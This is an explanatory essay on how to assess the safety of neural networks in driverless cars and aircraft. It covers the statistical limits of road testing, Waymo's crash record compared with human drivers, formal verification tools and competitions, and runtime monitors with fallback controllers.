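Regulators of civil aircraft use one failure in a billion flight hours, or 10^−9 per hour, as the target for faults that would destroy the aircraft. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing many machines at once shortens this, but it can still take decades. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has nearly 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). If all of them drove day and night, they would need about 86 years, or about 135 if one failure occurred.

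In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing could not quantify the reliability of life-critical software. They also rejected the popular workaround of having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The vote is far more reliable than any single version if the versions fail independently, but showing that they do, at the low failure rates life-critical software requires, would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

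Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in the same year by a different method. Suppose an assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

which is one half when s equals t. So a program that has run for a thousand hours has an even chance of lasting another thousand. That is little comfort to someone who needs it to last a billion.

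Comparing a car with human drivers sets a much lower target. In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far, and this would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To measure their death rate to within 20 percent, the cars would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

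Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, stated the objection as a lemma in 2017. If an accident has probability p per hour (with p below 0.1), a car driven for 1/p hours has a chance of at least e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, of having no accident. For small p the chance is about 37 percent. A developer who drives fewer than 1/p hours therefore can't expect to notice that the rate is as high as p. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues put human driving at about 10^−6 deaths per hour and thought society would want a machine to be a thousand times better, which makes p 10^−9. Driving for 1/p hours would then mean covering about 30 billion miles, and they pointed out that any change to the driving software would require driving that distance again.

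Companies testing cars with a person behind the wheel have long published disengagements, the times when that person takes over. Developers are tempted to count these because they are more frequent than deaths. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, partly because doing so rewards a company for reducing disengagements. As the software improves, the person may also trust it more and fail more often to take over when she should.

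### Smoke, software updates and new cities

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the test conditions resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. All three assumptions can fail for a network in a car.

Independence fails when one condition affects many trials. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and is perfectly safe except in dense wildfire smoke, which covers its cities on average one day every ten years. On such a day it has a fatal crash every 10,000 miles, or about 27 in total. Over the decade that averages 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If the crashes were independent, the fleet would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of driving 275 million miles without one. But it drives that far in less than three years, and has about a 76 percent chance of encountering no smoke, and so having no fatal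 crashes, in that time. Human drivers also face bad weather, but they differ in how they cope with it, whereas every car in the fleet runs the same network and has the same weakness.

Retraining the network changes the system and can make it worse at scenes it used to handle, so strictly the count of miles should restart from zero each time. Waymo (2026) reported in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 69 weeks. If a company with a fleet that size released new software monthly, each version would drive roughly 17 million miles. If no one died over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 17 per 100 million miles, about sixteen times the human rate. A death would lead the company to change the software, and as Zhao and colleagues note, the data on deaths could then be obsolete.

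A partial defence is that the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant through many network updates if a simple, unchanged emergency-stop system catches most of the network's errors. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers this only as a first approximation. A retrained network makes different errors, and the emergency system may be worse at catching them.

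Driving in a new city is a case of distribution shift, and crash rates differ widely between cities even for human drivers. By the estimates Waymo uses, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. None of the five cities in Waymo's published record has appreciable snow, so the record gives no bound on the failure rate in snow. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a person behind the wheel in Denver, which has appreciable snow.

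Assessors can allow for such doubts explicitly. The safety argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Dstl, a British defence laboratory, separate the statistical doubt from the doubt about whether the assumptions hold, then add the two together. If an assessor is 95 percent confident in a bound provided the assumptions hold, but only 80 percent sure that they hold, the test supports an overall confidence of about 76 percent. More test miles of the same kind would raise the 95 percent figure but would not make the assumptions any more certain.

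### Simulated miles and staged scenes

Simulation gets around the scarcity of dangerous situations. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Most simulated miles would be as uneventful as real ones if the developers simply copied ordinary traffic, so the benefit comes from choosing the scenes. Write q for how often a type of scene occurs per mile, and f for the share of those scenes in which the car fails. The failure rate per mile is then

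p = Σ q · f

where the sum runs over all types of scene. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and the car hits her in 1 of 1,000 such cases. That contributes 10^−9 to the failure rate, and confirming so low a figure on the road would take 3 billion miles. In a simulator or on a test track, 3,000 varied runs without a collision would show that f is below 1 in 1,000.

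The saving depends on knowing q, which only real driving can supply. The sum also leaves out any scene that nobody thought of. Finally, f must be the same in the simulator as on the street. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors argued that showing that it is the same is about as hard as validating the driving software directly, because the simulated pedestrians and drivers must react to the car as real ones would.

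A failure in simulation is therefore more informative than a success. When the simulated car hits someone, engineers can look at the recording, decide whether the scene is realistic, and fix the fault if it is. When the car passes, the result is only as reliable as the simulator. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the software avoids the mistakes people make, but the test can't reveal mistakes that only a network would make, because it covered only crashes that human drivers had.

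### Starting from prior confidence

The rule of three does not use what an assessor knows before the test. Two cars with equally long failure-free records get the same bound, even if only one has a thoroughly verified emergency system. Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 argument, later worked with Zhao and others on conservative Bayesian inference, a way to use such knowledge without exaggerating it.

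In Bayesian statistics, the assessor describes her beliefs about the failure rate with a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. The result can be misleading when failures are very rare, because few assessors can justify a complete distribution. They tend to pick a mathematically convenient one, and its shape strongly affects the result when there is little or no failure data. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for an engineering goal ε, a very low failure rate that the developers aimed for, and her confidence θ that they achieved it. Infinitely many priors fit these two values, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed, that the failure rate is no higher than p.

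When there have been no failures, it isn't hard to see what the most pessimistic prior looks like. It places the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After n miles without a failure, the confidence in the claim is then

c = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

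Solving for the mileage gives, to a very good approximation,

n ≈ ln[ (c / (1 − c)) · ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

In the worked case, the claim is that a driverless car is as safe as human drivers, so p is 1.09 × 10^−8 deaths per mile. The developers aimed for a car a hundred times safer, so ε is 1.09 × 10^−10. The assessor wants 95 percent confidence, so c / (1 − c) is 19. If she was 90 percent confident beforehand that the developers had met their goal, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.75, and she needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND study. If she was only 10 percent confident, the logarithm is ln(171), or 5.14, and she needs 476 million. The method and the RAND calculation require the same distance when her prior confidence is about 49 percent.

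The smaller figure assumes that the assessor is 90 percent confident, before any road testing, that the car is a hundred times safer than people. That assessor is already at least 90 percent confident that the car is as safe as people, and the 69 million miles raise that confidence from 90 to 95 percent. Most of the confidence therefore predates the testing, so the evidence for it matters a great deal.

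Zhao and colleagues name two main sources for the starting confidence that a system has no dangerous faults: simulation and the verification of safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. In the 2020 paper they add that the starting value should be based on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. Makers of railway signals or reactor protection systems may have such records. Driverless cars have a short record, and few have been through the same process, so ninety percent confidence would have to rest almost entirely on the safety subsystems and on evidence that they catch the network's errors.

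The method is more useful where the requirements are looser. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that inspects an offshore rig. The goal is at most one failure in 10,000 miles, and the claim to be supported is at most one in 1,000. An assessor who is 90 percent confident before testing that the vehicle meets the goal needs fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure to support the claim, whereas the rule of three requires about 3,000. Either distance is feasible. But no amount of testing in this framework can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about failure rates below it.

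### Waymo's 271 million miles

For a long time, no record of driverless driving was large enough to compare with such calculations. Waymo now publishes one. In March 2026 it reported 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, over 170 million driverless miles. The figure rose to 94 percent in the June update, which covered more than 220 million miles to the end of March, and to 95 percent in the update of 24 September, which covered 271.3 million miles to the end of June. Because the totals are cumulative, successive updates share most of their miles, so the rise from 92 to 95 percent is only weak evidence that the cars are improving.

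The table gives approximate crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages and the 95 percent bounds that follow from them. The rates are per million miles and include crashes that were someone else's fault. The bounds assume independent crashes and do not account for error in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Upper bound | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
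| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Chance no longer plausibly explains the difference for any of these outcomes. Even the bound for serious injury or death, which is based on three crashes, is about a seventh of the human rate.

The bounds apply to the whole car, including its several kinds of sensor and the remote staff who can advise it, so they give no failure rate for any network inside it. They exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles. They also pool every software release since the service began. Waymo says that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that researchers do the same pooling for automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's effect on road safety so far, but it is less useful to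 an assessor who has to approve the next release. Waymo itself says that the record isn't meant to settle whether a release is safe enough.

### Choosing the human driver

Waymo's own researchers developed the human benchmark in peer-reviewed papers. They took crashes from police records and mileage from public statistics, kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo drives, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also increased the count of injury crashes to include the estimated 32 percent that are never reported to the police. This adjustment multiplies the benchmark by almost 1.5. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent rather than 82.

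The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) built their own benchmark for human drivers from police records and federal mileage data, but had to rely on Waymo's figures for the driverless miles. Until June 2025, Waymo had to report even trivial contacts, such as a scraped undercarriage, to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes. So the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, which is 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). There were 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

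That result agrees with Waymo's in direction, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer crashes and about 76 percent fewer injury crashes, compared with the 90 percent reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports. Their benchmark for human drivers there is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.5, and the weighting towards busy streets probably explains much of the rest. In Austin, Waymo's cars had slightly more crashes than human drivers, but over very few miles.

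Part of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 crashed cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect for all driverless operators. Someone was injured in 28 percent of their crashes, compared with 66 percent of comparable human crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 percent, so occupancy accounts for about 42 percent of the gap. The paper is a single-author preprint that compares the severity and types of crashes, not their frequency, and cars with passengers may also take different routes. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

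Critics also dispute whether the average driver is the right standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider the comparison legitimate but write that beating the average driver does not make a fleet "safe". According to Infobae, other critics argue that comparing cars that have costly sensors with an average human fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, is evidence against part of this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the whole human fleet and 90 percent fewer than recent models driven by people, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference, at least in insurance claims.

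In the same article, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University raised a different objection, that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual incidents. An average can hide a serious weakness that rarely shows, as the second pedestrian detector's score hid its clustered misses. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation institute is more favourable. In a comment that Waymo published, she said that the company now drives enough to allow direct comparisons and that the agreement between cities strengthens the conclusions.

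Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they publish little or no mileage. IIHS president David Harkey accepted that these cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but he warned that the present reporting system can't keep track of a large expansion.

### Deaths

The rate of fatal crashes is not yet established. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result, so it doesn't report deaths as a separate category. Its total is now very close to the RAND study's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash up to the end of 2024. Federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local newspaper report. A motorcyclist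 ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and was struck by another car, whose driver fled.

With one fatal crash in 271 million miles, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 4.74 divided by the mileage, or 1.7 per 100 million miles. With two, it is 2.3. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or 2.2 per 100 million. A single crash therefore determines whether the upper bound is below or above the human rate, and the two counts don't cover the first five months of 2025. Both bounds also treat a crash that better software could have prevented the same as one like the motorcyclist's.

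This uncertainty may not last long. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo adds another 275 million in about 16 months, and if deaths stay rare, the bound will soon be clearly below the human rate. The thousandfold improvement that Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors had in mind would take far longer to show. The present fleet would need more than 140 years to drive 30 billion miles, and three times as long to show the rate with 95 percent confidence.

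Waymo could collect these miles only because it was already allowed to carry passengers without a driver. Its service accumulated a mileage that had looked infeasible for a test before release. An assessor who must decide on a new company's car, or on a machine that will never have thousands of copies in use, has no such record to consult.

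## Proving that a network behaves safely

A formal proof does not depend on how far a fleet has driven. A test samples some of the inputs a network may receive, while a proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has ever recorded. The claim to be proved has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs and Y is the set of outputs that engineers consider safe. If the proof is correct, the failure rate inside X is zero, whatever the mix of inputs and whether or not they are independent. But the proof gives no information about inputs outside X, so its value to an assessor depends on how much of the operational design domain X covers.

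Safety engineers used such proofs long before they used neural networks. Zhang and Li (2019) report in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends formal methods where the safety requirements are strictest. They add that the edition in force at the time did not recommend AI techniques, so it was no help in verifying a network.

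### Two neurons by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), so it turns negative numbers into zero. The output is

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose the machine is safe as long as y stays below 1.5. The simplest way to prove safety is interval arithmetic, which follows the smallest and largest possible values through the network. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so y is at most 2.

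This bound is correct but too loose to show that y stays below 1.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it allows for both to output 1 at once. That can't happen, because the first outputs 1 only if x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and the second only if x1 is 0 and x2 is 1.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack in the bound. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second neuron outputs zero and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 is smaller, the first neuron outputs zero and y equals x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the machine is safe. This limit is exact, because y reaches 1 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.

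The number of cases makes this approach difficult. Each neuron can be on or off, so a network with n neurons has up to 2^n combinations, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons. Many are impossible, such as the one in which both neurons above are on, and a good program discards those early. But the general problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest instances. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the factor that limits the approach.

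Modern programs try to avoid splitting by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the program finds the true limit without splitting any neurons. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the neurons' outputs add up from layer to layer, and the program usually has to split some neurons.

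It can also split the inputs. If it cuts the square of possible inputs into quarters, plain interval arithmetic gives a limit of 1 in each. Halving the range of each input makes 4 boxes for two inputs and 32 for five, which a computer can check quickly. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and halving all their ranges would make 2^3072 boxes. This is a major reason why proofs suit networks with few inputs.

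### Collision avoidance for drones

The first well-known proofs about a realistic network concerned ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. To replace it, they trained 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier versions of the system had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives advice for situations that fall between the simulated ones.

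Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to check those as well. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score. Until then, specialised programs had checked networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

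Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It first treats a neuron's input and output as two separate unknowns, whose values may be temporarily inconsistent, and then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after correcting that neuron five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

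The researchers tested ten properties. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total and about 37,000 splits per network. That is far fewer than 10^90, but still a lot of computing for a modest statement. Two more properties were that the network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks to which they applied. One property of a single network took 50 hours to prove.

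Two properties failed. Reluplex found that one network could give advice inconsistent with the original table. This discrepancy had also turned up in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other failure concerned 35 networks. The property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is distant and slow, but counterexamples showed that it sometimes is. The researchers decided that this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The mistake was therefore in the property, and it came to light only because the property was false. If the researchers had written a property that was too weak, Reluplex would have proved it and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

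### The 2026 competition

Developers of verification programs now compare them every year on shared problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen programs and 24 main sets of problems. The previous year's competition had eight teams and 16 main sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

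The ACAS Xu networks have become easy to verify. The three leading programs solved all 186 problems, including the property on which Reluplex had run out of time. The limit was 116 seconds per problem, and they often needed only two or three. Part of this speed comes from graphics processors. It gives proof an advantage over road testing, because developers who retrain such a network can repeat the proofs in minutes, whereas a count of failure-free miles strictly has to restart from zero.

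Overall, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 percent. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 adjustable numbers, and without them the share falls to 91 percent. A problem counts as solved if the program either proves the property or finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, 59 percent of the total, and refuted 1,182. The table shows its results on five of the sets.

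| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

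A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGGNet-16, an older image classifier, is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU, and the people who set the problems had removed the easy ones. Because the problems were selected, the 94 percent is not the chance that a company could verify its own network.

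The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for a carmaker. One of the three classifiers recognizes 96 percent of the signs in its German test set, but α,β-CROWN could not prove any robustness property for any of the three, and it refuted most of the properties it checked. These classifiers are an unusual type, with weights restricted to +1 and −1 to save energy, so other sign classifiers may do better.

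### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

An assessor who receives a proof has to trust the program that produced it. The competition offers limited reassurance, because its rules count a claimed proof as correct unless another program finds a valid counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the overall winner, and got full marks. Those proofs may be correct, but the problem-setters had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples and warned that this set might not expose faulty programs. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

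One set of problems contains hard-to-find counterexamples, planted to catch such errors. On that set, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong or unsupported answers and α,β-CROWN gave one, which was its only such answer in the main competition. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none on any set, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An assessor can reduce the danger by running two unrelated programs. It would be better for the program to write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

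Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in the machine, because most proof methods use exact real numbers, while a chip rounds after every step. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but if the chip subtracts before adding the 1, the result is 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the chip adds its terms.

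The competition's results for a car's adaptive cruise control show a trace of this. Of the 50 properties in that set, α,β-CROWN reported 34 as proved, and two other programs each reported 17 as refuted. Those numbers add up to 51, so the programs gave opposite answers for at least one property, yet none of them lost points. A rule for borderline cases probably explains this. If a counterexample violates the property only when the judges allow an error of 0.0001 in the network's output, the program that found it gets full marks, but the program that claimed a proof is not penalised.

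Rounding also affects the verification programs themselves. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower, and they acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee correct results. The developers of PyRAT, a newer program that came third in 2026, state that its bounds allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The objection that rounding errors could invalidate a proof is probably the easiest to answer. Engineers can require a safety margin. If the limit is 1.5, for instance, they can prove that the output y stays below 1.4 and then show that rounding on their chip can't shift it by 0.1. The margin has to be larger on chips that save power by storing numbers less precisely.

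### Controllers and the physics around them

The ACAS Xu proofs concern the network's advice, and good advice at each moment doesn't guarantee that two aircraft never collide. A proof that they never collide must also include the motion of the aircraft. Engineers call this a closed-loop proof because the network's output changes the physical state, which becomes the network's next input.

Adaptive cruise control is a good example. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a test problem in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration ten times a second. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car in front. The car in front starts to brake, and the task is to prove that for the next five seconds the distance never falls below

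10 + 1.4 · v

where v is the speed of the following car. At 30 metres per second, that is 52 metres.

The proof starts from the set of all states in which the cars are 79 to 100 metres apart, the following car is travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the leading car at 32 to 32.2. The program computes bounds on the acceleration the network could command anywhere in that set. It uses these bounds and the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the cars could be in a tenth of a second later. It repeats this fifty times and checks that none of the sets includes a state in which the cars are too close.

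Each computed set is slightly too large, and because it is the starting point for the next, the excess grows. After enough steps, the set may include a dangerous distance that the real cars would never reach. The usual remedy is to start from smaller sets and do more proofs. Covering all speeds between 20 and 35 metres per second for both cars, in steps of 0.2, would take 75 × 75 = 5,625 proofs. A third quantity divided just as finely would raise the number above 400,000. Closed-loop proofs are therefore practical for controllers with a few inputs. The programs are getting faster, and *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) noted speed-ups of up to tenfold on earlier results. Sasaki and colleagues still consider proofs for very large networks infeasible.

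Some safety proofs have no time limit. Engineers can train a second network, called a safety certificate, to mark out a region of states, then prove that every state in the region is safe and that the controller never steers the machine out of it. A machine that starts inside the region then stays safe for as long as the equations of motion hold. The 2026 competition included twelve certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Several programs proved six of them and refuted the other six.

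These proofs depend on the equations of motion as much as on the network. In the cruise control problem, the car in front brakes gently, at about 2 metres per second squared, so the proof would not cover an emergency stop, in which a car can easily brake three times as hard. Another set of problems, about keeping a drone stable, represents the drone's motion with a small network trained to imitate the real equations. The tool α,β-CROWN proved 68 of those 80 properties and refuted the rest, but the proofs show only that the controller stabilises the imitation, and measurements are needed to check whether the real drone moves in the same way.

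### Proofs about camera images

The cruise controller also relies on the distance it receives being correct. If that distance comes from a camera network, someone has to show that the network is right. X would then be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, which nobody can define in pixels. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to how networks are made. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, so its specification can refer to the code, but the specification of a learned system also has to cover the data and the training. They reviewed 217 papers and concluded that no method for certifying such systems existed at the time.

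Researchers therefore prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take an image x that a person has already labelled and show that the network gives the same answer for every image x' in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount δ:

|x'(i) − x(i)| ≤ δ for every pixel value i

Such a proof rules out attacks that exploit a network's brittleness, as long as they change that image by no more than δ. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved for 66 of 72 problems with a simplified object detector that at least one box would still report the object with enough confidence after any such change. The images measured 52 by 52 pixels, and a much smaller network had replaced most of the original detector.

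The sets of images in such proofs are tiny compared with ordinary variation on a road. A typical δ is one or two steps on a camera's brightness scale of 0 to 255. If the pedestrian changes her coat or takes a step to the left, thousands of pixel values change by much more than that, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also shows only that the network's answer stays the same, so if the network misses the pedestrian in the original image, it misses her in all the neighbouring images too.

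Developers can train a network so that proofs about it succeed more often, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition was trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It classifies 84 percent of the test images correctly. For 66 percent of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to two brightness steps alters the correct answer. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, classifies only 57 percent correctly, with proofs for 35 percent.

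Those percentages come from a test on 10,000 images. Each proof covers a single image, so when the camera takes a new picture, nobody has a proof about it, and the verification program may need many minutes to find one. The developers can only estimate that proofs would succeed for about 66 percent of new images. Like any statistical estimate, this one depends on assumptions, including that the new images resemble the test set.

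### Describing images by a few numbers

One reply is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. A program G draws an image from a short list of numbers z, such as the position of the camera, and the engineers prove that

for every z in Z, f(G(z)) is in Y

The set Z is easy to write down and the combined network has few inputs, so the methods that work for controllers can also be used for systems with cameras.

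G can be a learned image generator. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The generator draws the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent everything else, such as changes in the surroundings. Several programs proved 59 of the 60 properties about the steering command and refuted the last. In another set, the generator draws a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The best programs proved 8 of the 21 properties in this set and refuted 12.

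The proof covers only images the generator can produce. Two numbers can't represent every combination of rain, shadow, rubber marks and parked vehicles on a taxiway. If the generator was trained on the same recordings as the steering network, it will probably lack the same scenes. A proof over all of Z would then succeed even if the network fails in one of those missing scenes.

In principle, this gap can be narrowed. If engineers prove that the network behaves correctly for every generated image and every image within δ of one, the proof also covers any real image within δ of a generated one. They can then test how often real images are that close. If 3,000 independent real images all were, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 real images fall outside the proof. With current generators and the values of δ that programs can handle, this test would almost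 certainly fail, because a real photograph and a generated one usually differ by far more than two brightness steps.

A simulator that works from measurements of a real place avoids some of this. For a set of test problems called MetaRoom, researchers scanned indoor scenes in detail and computed what a camera would record as it moves or turns slightly. In 93 of 100 cases, the best programs proved that the network still recognizes the object after the movement. However, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. At that scale, one metre of straight travel in one room would take 50,000 proofs. This might be worth the computing time for a fixed camera in a factory that always films the same few objects. A city street would have to be scanned again whenever the scene changed, for example when someone parked a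 van.

A more practical reply is to leave perception out of the proof and limit what the proof requires of it. Engineers could prove that the cruise controller keeps a safe distance whenever the measured distance is within, say, 2 metres of the true one. By simple addition, the probability of getting too close is then at most

P(the measurement is off by more than 2 metres) + P(the cars move in a way the model leaves out)

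The engineers cannot prove that either term is small, but they can bound the first by testing, and the requirement is much simpler than correct perception in general. It also gives them a number to improve, for instance by adding a radar. The same reasoning applies if they prove that a simple fallback controller is safe and let the network drive only while that controller could still take over. For a driverless car, though, the first term would have to be far smaller than affordable testing can confirm.

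## Limiting the damage with monitors and fallbacks

Even if nobody can prove that a network is correct, a simpler, separate component may still prevent it from causing harm. A runtime monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs during operation and can override the network. When the monitor steps in, a fallback has to bring the machine to a safe state, where it can no longer cause that harm. The fallback can be a second controller, an emergency brake or a person.

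Adding a monitor and a fallback moves the safety claim from the network to those two parts. This helps the assessor only if they are easier to assess than the network and still work in the situations where the network fails.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade a running machine's software without trusting the new version. A high-performance but unverified controller runs the machine most of the time. A verified controller, simple enough for formal proofs, stands by, and a switching rule decides which of the two has control.

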